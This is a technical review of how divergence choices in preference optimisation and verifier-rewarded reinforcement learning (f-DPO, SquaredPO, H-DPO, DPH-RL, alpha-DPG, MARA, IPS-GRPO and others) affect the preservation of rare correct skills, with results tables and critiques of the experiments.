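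Go and colleagues tested four divergences on thirteen tasks, including summarisation, code generation and reducing gender bias. No divergence was best everywhere, but Jensen–Shannon often gave a good balance between meeting the target and keeping variety. It frequently beat forward KL by a wide margin, even when they measured success by forward KL from the target. The differences persisted as model size increased from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

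It seems odd that minimising forward KL should be a poor way to reduce forward KL. The training signal suggests an explanation. f-DPG samples from the policy and gives each sample a reward of −f'(pi/p). Shifted so that a sample with pi = p gets zero, the rewards are:

| Divergence | Target probability is 10,000 times the policy's | Target probability is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 9,999 | −1 |
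| Reverse KL | 9.2 | minus infinity |
| Jensen–Shannon | 8.5 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL relies on rare samples with huge weights, which make the gradient noisy. Reverse KL has no finite value for samples that the target excludes. Jensen–Shannon avoids both problems, so it can be easier to train with. But it rewards an under-represented response only moderately, so its average gradient towards a mode that has nearly vanished is much weaker, and it can be worse at restoring rare skills.

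f-PO, a later method, also belongs to this family. As Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, it minimises a divergence to a target model and does not replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective.

#### APO's moving alpha

APO (Wang, 2025) changes the divergence during training. It samples eight answers to each prompt and builds a target distribution over them that favours those with higher rewards. Training minimises an alpha-divergence between the policy and this target, starting near forward KL at alpha = 0.9. One version moves towards reverse KL, as far as alpha = 0.35, only while the policy is confident and improving. This is intended to make the policy find good answers first and concentrate on them later.

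The schedule made little difference. Wang trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems of medium difficulty with five methods: three versions of APO, a forward-KL method, and GSPO (a more stable variant of GRPO). All five finished with a similar average reward, between about 0.6 and 0.7. Values of alpha below about 0.3 consistently caused entropy to collapse without a clear gain in reward.

The target covers only the eight sampled answers, so forward KL is "mass-covering" only over those answers. A method that the policy uses 1% of the time is missing from 92% of such groups, and forward KL does nothing to preserve what the target omits. APO also measures change from the policy's previous version, so it has no fixed record of what the original model could do.

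### A forward KL to the current policy

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, add a second penalty to the usual reverse KL. The usual penalty keeps the policy near the original model, and the new one keeps each update near the policy that generated the current samples. Their main method, DAR, uses reverse KL for both. To test that choice, they trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers with two versions of PPO that differed only in the direction of the second KL penalty. Across three random seeds, the forward-KL version learned more steadily but finished with a lower reward. They conclude that covering all the current policy's modes made the forward-KL version too cautious.

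Both versions kept the reverse-KL penalty towards the *reference model*, so this result does not show that replacing it with a forward-KL penalty lowers reward. The result may also have a simpler explanation. He and colleagues put the forward-KL estimate into PPO's advantage, the reward signal for each sample. If the code treats the estimate as a fixed number, as PPO normally does, the update does not follow the forward KL's gradient.

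Like resetting the reference model during training, a penalty towards the current policy cannot protect a skill that the policy has already lost. He and colleagues show that two reverse KLs are equivalent to a single one towards a blend of the two models:

original^w · current^(1 − w), renormalised

Most of the DAR experiments gave the original model a weight w of 0.1. At that weight, a skill that has fallen from 1% to one in a million makes up only 2.5 in a million of the blend. DAR scored well with AI judges, but the reference in its penalty drifts with the policy.

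### When preferred answers lose probability

DPO can lower the probability of the answers people preferred. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Researchers call this *probability displacement*.

Pipano and colleagues looked for a generator f that would resist it. They first show that a smooth f need not be convex, as long as it still meets f-DPO's condition on f' near zero. They then argue that f should have its minimum at u = 1 or above. The generator u log u, which gives ordinary DPO, has its minimum at 0.37, and chi-PO's has its minimum at 0.57. They choose

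f(u) = (log u)²/2

which has its minimum at exactly 1 and stops being convex once u exceeds 2.7. They call the resulting method SquaredPO.

The argument about the minimum is weaker than it looks, because adding a multiple of u − 1 to a generator moves the minimum but leaves the f-DPO loss unchanged. The adjusted reverse-KL generator, u log u − u + 1, has its minimum at 1, so whether DPO passes the test depends on how one writes its generator. Pipano and colleagues present the condition as necessary but do not claim it is sufficient.

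The shape of the new loss better explains why it helps. Its derivative is (log u)/u, so SquaredPO behaves like DPO with a separate penalty strength of beta/u for each answer. When a preferred answer falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its penalty strength becomes ten times larger.

SquaredPO also needs much smaller changes to fit the same preferences. Suppose raters favour one answer by 4 to 1 and beta is 0.01, as in the experiments. To match those odds, DPO has to change the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 10^60. SquaredPO can match them by cutting the rejected answer to about 1/38 of its reference probability. Because DPO requires such a large change, training can keep pushing probabilities down for as long as it runs.

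#### Results over four epochs

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model, and the table gives the trained model's win rate after one, two and four passes through the data:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | chi-PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
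| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch kept losing probability in every later epoch, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a smaller Qwen model and another dataset, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. Many preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but the extreme losses disappeared.

These results show that SquaredPO avoids damage from long training, but not that it learns much, since its win rate never rose more than about a point above 50%. The experiments used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might help. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO scored almost the same on general chat benchmarks.

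SquaredPO's generator would also protect rare skills unusually well if it were used in a true penalty over all responses. Reducing a skill's probability from 1% to one in a million would then add 0.42 to the penalty, about five times as much as under forward KL. But SquaredPO trains on fixed pairs, so its loss protects only the answers in those pairs.

### Responses outside the pairs

The same limit applies to every offline method in the f-DPO family. For each pair, the loss depends only on u for the preferred answer and u for the rejected one. Suppose both answers to a combinatorics problem use induction, and the reference model would use a generating function 1% of the time. The policy could move all of that 1% to other responses outside the pair without changing the loss. This is true for every f, including those with an infinite penalty for reducing a response's probability to zero.

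Pipano and colleagues prove that the f-DPO loss can be derived from two different objectives. The intended one penalises divergence from the reference policy over all responses, while the other penalises it only on responses in the dataset. Optimal policies for the second objective can give zero probability to responses outside the dataset. The loss can therefore be the same for a policy that stays near the reference everywhere and one that does so only on the dataset's pairs.

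In practice, training starts from the reference model and changes shared parameters gradually, so unseen responses do not automatically disappear. Their probabilities depend on how the updates generalise. An update that favours a tidy induction proof may also favour other tidy proofs, or it may favour other proofs by induction.

Including a rare method in the preference pairs is not enough to protect it. Every f-DPO loss encourages the method relative to its rival if it is the preferred answer and discourages it if it is the rejected one, in which case f affects only how far its probability must fall. Few pairs include a rare method at all, so the selection of pairs usually affects it more than the divergence does.

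### Sharper on purpose

In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) argue that reverse KL is sometimes not mode-seeking enough. When they used it to fit a single bell curve to a target whose two peaks were not cleanly separated, the curve spread across both peaks and the valley between them. They worry that a language model trained this way would produce poor responses from such valleys.

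Their method, H-DPO, splits the reverse KL into an entropy term and a term that favours responses likely under the reference model. It then multiplies the entropy term by a weight w. The optimum becomes

pi\*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1/w) · exp[r(y)/(w · beta)]

With w = 1, this is the ordinary tilted distribution. Lowering w makes the policy sharper and requires changing only one coefficient of the DPO loss in the code.

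Unlike changing f, changing w alters the balance between equally rewarded answers. If the reference model gives two such answers 99% and 1% of the time, the optimum gives the rarer one 0.3% of the time at w = 0.8 and 2.1% at w = 1.2. H-DPO can therefore be used to suppress rare answers or to favour them, depending on w.

Omura and colleagues trained a model based on Mistral 7B on general preference data, with three random seeds. The table shows single-answer scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval), and entropy at a temperature of 1:

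| Entropy weight w | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4% | 28.8% | 59.6% | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 60.2% | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 60.9% | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 59.9% | 0.98 |

A slightly sharper policy did better on all three, although the GSM8K differences are about as large as the variation between seeds.

The researchers also measured pass@k at several temperatures. On GSM8K, the sharper models generally solved more problems than DPO, even with many attempts. On HumanEval, sharpening made almost no difference at large k, and beyond 100 attempts the *less* sharp setting, w = 1.1, did best. They suggest that precision helps in mathematics, while variety helps in programming, where problems have many valid solutions. Alternatively, the extra variety on GSM8K may have been mostly arithmetic slips, so removing it made correct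 reasoning more likely to end in the correct answer.

### Entropy or competence?

Entropy can be a misleading measure of whether a model has kept its rare skills. In the GSM8K result, coverage rose as entropy fell. A policy could also lose a rare method completely and still have higher entropy, if it varied its wording more. The choice between a method used 99% of the time and one used 1% of the time contributes at most 0.056 nats to a model's entropy, while the entropy gap between reverse and forward KL in the f-DPO table is 0.76.

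| Method | Main measures | Coverage at large k |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | Preference accuracy, judge's choice, entropy, word overlap | Not measured |
| f-DPG | Distance to the target, task success, variety | No pass@k among its main findings |
| APO | Average reward | Not measured |
| DAR and its ablation | Reward, judge's choice | Not measured |
| SquaredPO | Judge's choice, probability of preferred answers | Not measured |
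| H-DPO | Task scores, entropy, word overlap | Measured on two benchmarks |

f-DPG's distance to the target does account for missing modes, at least in principle. Even so, losing a 1% mode adds so little to the forward KL that a small improvement in common responses could hide it.

Only H-DPO's tests come close to measuring rarely sampled skills, but they vary the weight on entropy and don't compare forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. Their main comparison is between H-DPO and ordinary DPO. To find out which skills either method had lost, the researchers would also have needed to test the model from before preference training on the same problems and count the ones it solved but the trained models didn't.

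## Do they keep rare correct answers when a checker gives the reward?

The main tests of other divergences when a checker gives the reward are *The Choice of Divergence* and the theorem-proving study by Kruszewski and colleagues, both published at ICLR 2026.

### Rehearsing what the reference has mastered

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, keeps the checker's reward but applies a divergence to only some of the training prompts:

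1. Before training, the reference model answers every prompt eight times, and the checker marks the answers.
2. A prompt counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct (seven for Qwen models). The reference then answers it once more. If that answer is correct, the code stores it. If not, the prompt leaves the mastered set.
3. On unmastered prompts, the policy trains for reward with no divergence penalty.
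4. On mastered prompts, the policy gets no reward. It minimises a divergence from the reference, estimated on the stored answers and multiplied by a coefficient, eta.

In the main SQL experiment, 2,248 of the 8,958 prompts were mastered. Each training step combined 2,048 new responses to unmastered prompts with 256 stored answers.

With forward KL, step 4 amounts to imitating the reference's correct answers. The code stores only correct answers, so the target on these prompts is the filtered model (the reference restricted to correct answers).

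Jensen–Shannon's pull on a stored token depends on how far the token's probability has fallen, while forward KL's pull is always 1. Jensen–Shannon's pull is zero while the policy still gives the token its old probability, peaks at about 0.12 when the probability has fallen to 30% of its old value, and drops to 0.02 at 1%. The runs used an eta of 0.2 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.01 for forward KL, so the weighted pulls were roughly similar in size.

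### Results on SQL and untrained mathematics

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries using the Bird dataset. They tested it on Bird, Spider (which uses databases from other domains) and six mathematics benchmarks not used in training. The last column shows average coverage on the six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Untrained mathematics |
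|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, alpha = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| DPH-RL, alpha = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.62 |
| DPH-RL, alpha = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
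| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

DPH-RL with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon kept mathematics scores at about the base model's level, while the reverse-KL run lost 12 points. Every method lost coverage on Spider, but forward KL lost about 40% less than the reverse-KL run. On Bird, none of the trained models matched the base model's pass@16, although both DPH-RL variants beat its pass@8. The Bird figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers trained each method three times and kept the model with the highest pass@16 there.

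A larger model, OmniSQL-32B, lost less. Its pass@16 on Bird fell from 79.8 to 78.8 under GRPO, but rose to 80.8 with forward KL and 81.9 with Jensen–Shannon. That comparison did not include a reverse-KL run.

When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the outcome depended on the model. Average coverage for Llama fell from 55.06 to 49.64 with reverse KL and to 54.44 with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rose with every method, from 65.39 to 68.01 with reverse KL, 70.39 with forward KL and 70.74 with Jensen–Shannon. Before these runs, the researchers removed every problem that the reference model failed in all eight attempts. A problem that it solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being removed, so the training set contained few of the problems where a rare skill matters most.

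They also built a model that answered SQL questions in five recognisable styles and drew 32 samples per question after training. With reverse KL, most outputs used one style, while forward KL preserved several. This is direct evidence about modes, but all five styles were well established in the starting model, so the experiment does not test what happens to a mode with a 1% share.

#### Which questions did the models keep?

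The researchers took the questions that the base model had solved within eight attempts and counted how many each trained model still solved. GRPO and DAPO models still solved only about 85% of them. The reverse-KL model kept more on Bird, its training task, but fell to GRPO's level on Spider. The Jensen–Shannon model solved the most new questions on Bird, and the forward-KL model solved more new ones on Spider.

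Some of the apparent forgetting is due to chance, since an unchanged model would also fail some of these questions on a second try. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the 85% figure.

### Direction, data or samples?

The reverse-KL run differs from the DPH-RL runs in more than the direction of the KL. It used all prompts for reward training, including the mastered ones, and computed its penalty on new samples from the policy. The DPH-RL runs used only unmastered prompts for reward training and computed their divergence on stored answers from the reference model.

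The reverse-KL run also used the standard GRPO implementation. If that includes GRPO's usual k3 estimator, the gradient of its penalty was a poorly sampled estimate of the *forward*-KL gradient. The runs being compared would then differ mostly in where their samples came from.

Other results from the same experiments help separate these factors. Cutting Jensen–Shannon's eta from 0.2 to 0.01 left almost no penalty, but the policy still got no reward on mastered prompts. Spider pass@16 was 80.8, compared with 76.7 for DAPO, which trained for reward on all prompts. More than half of Jensen–Shannon's advantage over DAPO on Spider therefore appeared with a very weak penalty. On Bird, Jensen–Shannon with the lower eta had no advantage over DAPO (68.1 against 69.0).

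The runs in the alpha rows use the same data split, stored answers and eta, so they give the best evidence that the divergence itself matters. As alpha rises from 0.2 to 0.8, pass@16 rises by 3.5 points on Spider and 1.3 on Bird. Switching to forward KL changes more than alpha, because the forward-KL loss keeps pushing up a stored answer's probability even when that answer has lost no probability, while the alpha losses do not.

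On mathematics, most of forward KL's gain over the reverse-KL run seems to have come from the split and the stored answers. With alpha at 0.2, which is close to reverse KL, DPH-RL closed 9.5 points of the 12.5-point gap between the two.

### The prompts that get no rehearsal

DPH-RL protects answers to prompts that the reference nearly always solves. If the reference solves a prompt 10% of the time, it has about a one in 43,000 chance of getting at least six of eight answers right, so the prompt almost never enters the mastered set. On such a prompt, the policy trains for reward with no divergence term, and nothing in the loss preserves the occasional correct answer.

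*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR helps on prompts where the model's most common answer is correct, and does harm where the model can produce a correct answer but it isn't the most common one. It argues that the second group most needs protection, but DPH-RL applies its divergence to the first.

DPH-RL stores only one answer to each mastered prompt, so it may miss an unusual solution. If 1% of the reference's correct answers use a particular method, about 22 of the 2,248 stored answers will use it. The policy will keep the method on the other prompts only if what it learns from those 22 answers generalises.

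#### Applying the divergence to everything

An ablation with Jensen–Shannon varied the threshold for counting a prompt as mastered. In the last row, every prompt received both the reward and the divergence:

| Correct answers required | Prompts with a divergence | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
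| 7 of 8 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 87.2 |
| 6 of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| 5 of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 88.9 |
| Full data | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Rehearsing answers to every prompt gave the best coverage, and on Bird it beat the base model's 75.0. But it also gave the lowest greedy accuracy in the table, slightly below GRPO's on both benchmarks.

For rare skills, this setting is the most promising one in the paper, but the researchers reject it for two reasons. First, if the reference solved a prompt only once in eight attempts, storing that one success gives a biased picture of what the reference does. However, the bias favours rare successes, which a developer may want to keep. Second, the policy could satisfy both the reward and the divergence by memorising the stored answer. But memorised training answers would not raise coverage on test questions.

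The 8-of-8 row, which the researchers recommend, used fewer than a third as many prompts as the 6-of-8 row but did better. It stored all eight answers to each prompt instead of one, so it had 5,536 stored answers against 2,248. The number of stored answers may matter more than the number of prompts.

### Other teams' comparisons

*DyJR* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of the divergence. Its method stores the policy's own correct answers from the last eight training steps and penalises the policy for moving away from them. With the same stored answers and coefficient, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 29.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with reverse KL, 32.5% with forward KL and 34.1% with Jensen–Shannon. GRPO without stored answers averaged 29.8%.

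The reverse-KL and forward-KL figures come from single runs and measure mean accuracy rather than coverage. The loss formula could also have affected them. If the code applied the raw generator u log u to stored answers, reverse KL would have pushed each answer down towards 37% of its old probability. That effect would come from the estimator and would be little evidence about the direction of the KL.

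A separate ablation in *DyJR* supports rehearsing answers to harder prompts. The method scored 30.4% when it stored answers only from prompts where all eight attempts succeeded, and 34.1% when it could also store correct answers from harder prompts.

Re-runs of DPH-RL itself were less favourable. In *DyJR* it scored 31.3%, 1.5 points above GRPO. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and found no advantage. DPH-RL averaged 24.0% at pass@1 and 45.1% at pass@8, compared with 24.8% and 45.4% for GRPO. GRPO had not lowered average pass@8 below the base model's 44.2%, so DPH-RL had little loss to prevent.

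### Alpha-DPG: putting correctness in the target

A forward-KL penalty still has to compete with the reward, even when it covers every prompt. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) treats each solution strategy as one outcome with its own reward. At the optimum, all the strategies other than the best one keep a combined share of at most

beta · (1 − s)/gap

where s is the reference's share of the best strategy and gap is the smallest difference between its reward and another strategy's.

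When a checker gives the reward, methods that succeed more often have a higher average reward. If the best method succeeds 90% of the time and the others 50%, the gap in average reward is 0.4. At a beta of 0.01, the others together keep at most 2.5% of the probability. A policy could avoid this loss by keeping each method's successful attempts and dropping only its failures.

The filtered model does exactly that, and Kruszewski and colleagues make it the explicit target. If c is the reference's success rate on a prompt, the target p gives a correct answer the probability ref/c and a wrong answer zero. Their method, alpha-DPG, samples answers from the policy and gives each a *pseudo-reward*, a score that depends on the policy's own probabilities:

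min[(p/pi)^alpha − 1, 10]

(The paper counts alpha from the other end, so its 0.25 appears as 0.75 below.) A wrong answer always scores −1. A correct answer scores 0 if the policy already gives it the right probability, and more if the policy gives it too little:

| Alpha | Correct answer at a tenth of its target probability | At a ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward KL) | 9.0 | 10 (9,999 without the cap) |
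| 0.75 | 4.6 | 10 (999 without the cap) |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 10 (99 without the cap) |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

At an alpha of 0.001, the pseudo-reward is nearly the same for rare and common correct answers, so training is close to ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness. At high alpha, a rare correct answer gets a large bonus. The cap of 10 keeps a single such answer from dominating an update. Without the cap, training was unstable when alpha was about 0.5 or higher.

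The algorithm computes p using the success rate c, which it estimates from the four answers it has just sampled for the problem. Estimating c from 128 reference samples instead gave no clear improvement.

#### Why alpha trades accuracy for variety

Kruszewski and colleagues prove a formula that splits the alpha-divergence into two parts. Let A be the policy's accuracy on a prompt, and let D be the divergence between its correct answers (rescaled to add up to one) and the target. In the numbering used above, the total is

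(1 − A^(1 − alpha))/[alpha · (1 − alpha)] + A^(1 − alpha) · D

As alpha approaches zero, the first part grows like (1 − A)/alpha, while the second stays finite. Accuracy then outweighs everything else.

On the combinatorics problem, the filtered model uses the rare method in 3.2% of its answers. Under forward KL, cutting that share tenfold increases the divergence as much as losing 4.5 percentage points of accuracy from a perfect score. At an alpha of 0.001, the same cut increases it as much as losing about 0.002 percentage points.

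### Results in Lean

In the Lean experiment, Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on about 9,800 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpha = 1 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| Alpha = 0.75 | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| Alpha = 0.25 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
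| Alpha = 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Alpha = 0.04 | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| Alpha = 0.03 | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| Alpha = 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, reverse KL with beta = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| GRPO rewarded for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| ReMax, another policy-gradient method | 69.6% | 84.5% |

The forward-KL end clearly improves on the base model's precision (pass@1) and slightly improves on its coverage (pass@256). The reverse-KL end is close to GRPO on both.

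With 200 test problems, half a percentage point is one problem. The best alpha-DPG run solved 177, the base model 173, GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty 174, and GRPO without a penalty 162. The 15-problem gap between alpha-DPG and GRPO without a penalty is substantial, but a gap of three or four is too small to establish that one method has better coverage. Coverage also drops by nine problems when alpha goes from 0.04 to 0.03, even though the pseudo-rewards are nearly identical, and partly recovers at 0.02. Chance variation between runs probably explains much of that drop.

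The proofs became less varied as alpha fell. The entropy of the premises (previously proved lemmas) that the proofs used was 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 at an alpha of 0.75, 2.54 at 0.001 and 2.60 for GRPO. On one test problem that the researchers examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof all 16 times.

#### Slowing a loss is easier than reversing it

The large bonus for a rare proof applies only if the policy samples one. Alpha-DPG drew four proofs per problem at a time, and about ten per training problem over the whole run. A proof that the policy samples 1% of the time would have appeared for only about one problem in ten. Much of the preserved coverage must therefore come from how updates on one problem affect others, or from shifting less probability toward common proofs.

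A toy experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to recover a rare mode when training uses only the policy's own samples. They simulated GRPO-style training with two equally rewarded modes and tracked what happened after one became so rare that a group would contain less than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of such modes rose back above that level in the next 200 updates.

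If developers sample only from the reference model and keep the correct answers, the forward-KL version of alpha-DPG becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those answers. The model then doesn't have to rediscover a proof it has stopped producing, but it trains on a fixed set of examples, which it can overfit. DPH-RL with forward KL does the same on the prompts the model has already mastered.

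The Lean evidence comes from one model and one task. Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs, so lucky final answers can't explain the high coverage, but this also makes the task unlike most RLHF tasks.

### Matching a distribution within each group

DMPO, the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, adds a matching term to GRPO. For each group of eight sampled answers, it builds a target that weights each answer by exp(reward/temperature), then compares this target with the policy's relative weighting of the eight. *Beyond Mode Collapse* presents this as an approximation to forward KL, but uses a squared error as the loss because the ratios in forward KL can make the gradient explode.

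The researchers tested DMPO on ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Their main measure, the quality ratio, compares a model's solution with one from a standard algorithm and counts an invalid solution as zero.

| Benchmark | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems in text, quality ratio | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Optimisation problems with images, quality ratio | 38.4% | 43.1% |
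| Mathematics, average accuracy on six benchmarks | 42.5% | 44.5% |

These are gains in the quality of typical answers. Better optimisation could produce these gains without preserving any rare method, and the experiments did not measure coverage at large k. DMPO also ended with lower entropy than GRPO, which the researchers interpret as structured diversity.

The matching term does little to protect a rare method because it measures the policy's preference for an answer by the average log probability per token. The log probabilities of choosing a 99% method and a 1% one differ by 4.6 nats, but averaged over a 400-token answer, about the length DMPO produced, the difference is only 0.011 nats per token.

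As with APO, the target also covers only the sampled answers, a limit that the paper acknowledges for groups with no valid solution.

Changing the divergence alone did not produce the gains. On the problems with images, a Jensen–Shannon version reached a quality ratio of 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO, and matching without GRPO's reward term reached 38.5%. Only combining GRPO with the squared error did clearly better.

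### What coverage costs

In the Lean experiment, raising alpha from 0.001 to 0.75 made 14 more of the 200 test problems solvable within 256 attempts, but lowered the expected number of correct first attempts by 19. Raising it only to 0.1 made nine more problems solvable and lowered the expected number of correct first attempts by about nine.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how people use the model. In theorem proving, Lean can check hundreds of attempts automatically, and one valid proof is enough. The benefit also appears well before 256 attempts, since the base model caught up with GRPO at about 16. A person who asks a chatbot for one answer is affected by the lower precision and would rarely see the extra coverage.

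DPH-RL's main SQL runs show that training can improve on GRPO's coverage without lowering accuracy. Training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the 6-of-8 split beat GRPO on both greedy accuracy and pass@16. Rehearsing every prompt raised pass@16 on Bird by another 4.2 points but lowered greedy accuracy by 5.4.

Some methods can also trade accuracy for coverage without changing the divergence. In Lean, GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs matched the coverage of alpha-DPG (alpha = 0.1) and was slightly more accurate. ReMax kept more coverage than plain GRPO at nearly the same accuracy.

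## Can rare skills be kept without changing the divergence?

Several remedies keep the reverse KL but change the reward, reweight the two parts of the penalty, or give the policy extra data to imitate. The bonus for unlikely correct proofs in the Lean experiment is one example.

### Making good answers equally likely

At the exact optimum, a rare answer is as likely as a common one only if its reward is higher by beta times the log of the ratio between their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this condition into a training rule, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA):

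1. Set a threshold, and count every sampled response that scores at or above it as good.
2. Take the good response with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + beta · log[ref(z)/ref(y)]. Other responses keep their rewards.

Putting the new reward into the tilted distribution gives each good response a weight of

ref(y) · exp(r(z)/beta) · ref(z)/ref(y) = ref(z) · exp(r(z)/beta)

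The response's own reference probability cancels, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum.

On the combinatorics problem, the reference model uses the common method 30% of the time and the rare one 1%. If we treat each method as a single response and set beta to 0.1, the rare method gets an extra reward of 0.1 · log 30 = 0.34. The optimum then uses each method half the time. Changing the divergence cannot equalize the methods this way, because every f-divergence keeps equally rewarded answers in their reference proportions.

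However, MARA does little to bring back a method that has nearly vanished. Suppose two correct methods start with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the rarer one has fallen to one in a million. The upward pull on its logit, before multiplying by beta, is 0.000014 under MARA, compared with 0.000009 under the ordinary reverse KL and 0.01 under the forward KL. MARA therefore works only if the policy still samples the skill and the reward places it above the threshold.

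Giving every response equal probability also doesn't give every method equal probability. There are far more long correct solutions than short ones, so the target favours wordy answers. If a correct solution is 100 tokens longer than the anchor and each extra token lowers its log probability by half a nat, it would receive a bonus of 5 at a beta of 0.1, or 0.05 at a beta of 0.001, when training starts. The reward for correctness is 1.

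#### How MARA performed

When the task was to answer 1 or 2, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, while many MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often. These runs learned the required format as well as the ordinary runs did, and MARA worked with either direction of KL. The task suits MARA because both answers are short and easy to sample.

The creative task is harder. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. RLOO is the policy-gradient method to which they added MARA, and the reward column comes from a second reward model that they did not use in training:

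| Training | Reward | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA gave more varied wording and higher rewards, but it recovered none of the semantic diversity that training had removed. The forward-KL version produced more distinct answers than the base model, but the difference is less than twice its standard error. One would expect varied wording from a target that treats every string as a separate answer.

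In a drug design test, MARA found 6,834 good molecules within a fixed budget, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, the standard method. Its advantage depended on the settings, and neither method consistently found a wider range of molecular structures.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues, who showed that exact gradient ascent favours common answers, propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Averaged over the policy's samples, the update becomes

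Σ p(o) · [r(o)/p(o)] · ∇log p(o) = Σ r(o) · ∇log p(o)

The outcome's probability cancels, so common outcomes no longer get larger updates. Without a KL penalty, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The right-hand side is also the gradient for minimising a *forward* KL from that target to the policy. The reward term therefore behaves like a forward KL, even if the penalty towards the reference remains a reverse KL.

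In practice, very rare outcomes don't get the strong pull that this implies. The method, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. An outcome that appears once in a group of 16 has its reward multiplied by at most 16, and a floor on the estimate can lower this to 5. An outcome with a probability of one in a million would need a multiplier of a million, and it would be absent from almost every group.

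The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers that a program can list in full. The scores are the percentage of valid answers that appeared in each trained model's samples:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

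These gains are large and averaged over five seeds, but they depend on the group size. On causal graphs, groups of four recovered only 17.6% of the answers, barely more than GRPO. The 43.9% in the table is the best of the fifteen settings tested.

Sinha and colleagues also report that IPS-GRPO has a large advantage in designing molecules. On one task, it found 1,478 good molecules, while REINVENT found about one in 5,000 evaluations. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the task, adapted from the same source, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100. The weak baseline may therefore explain much of the gap.

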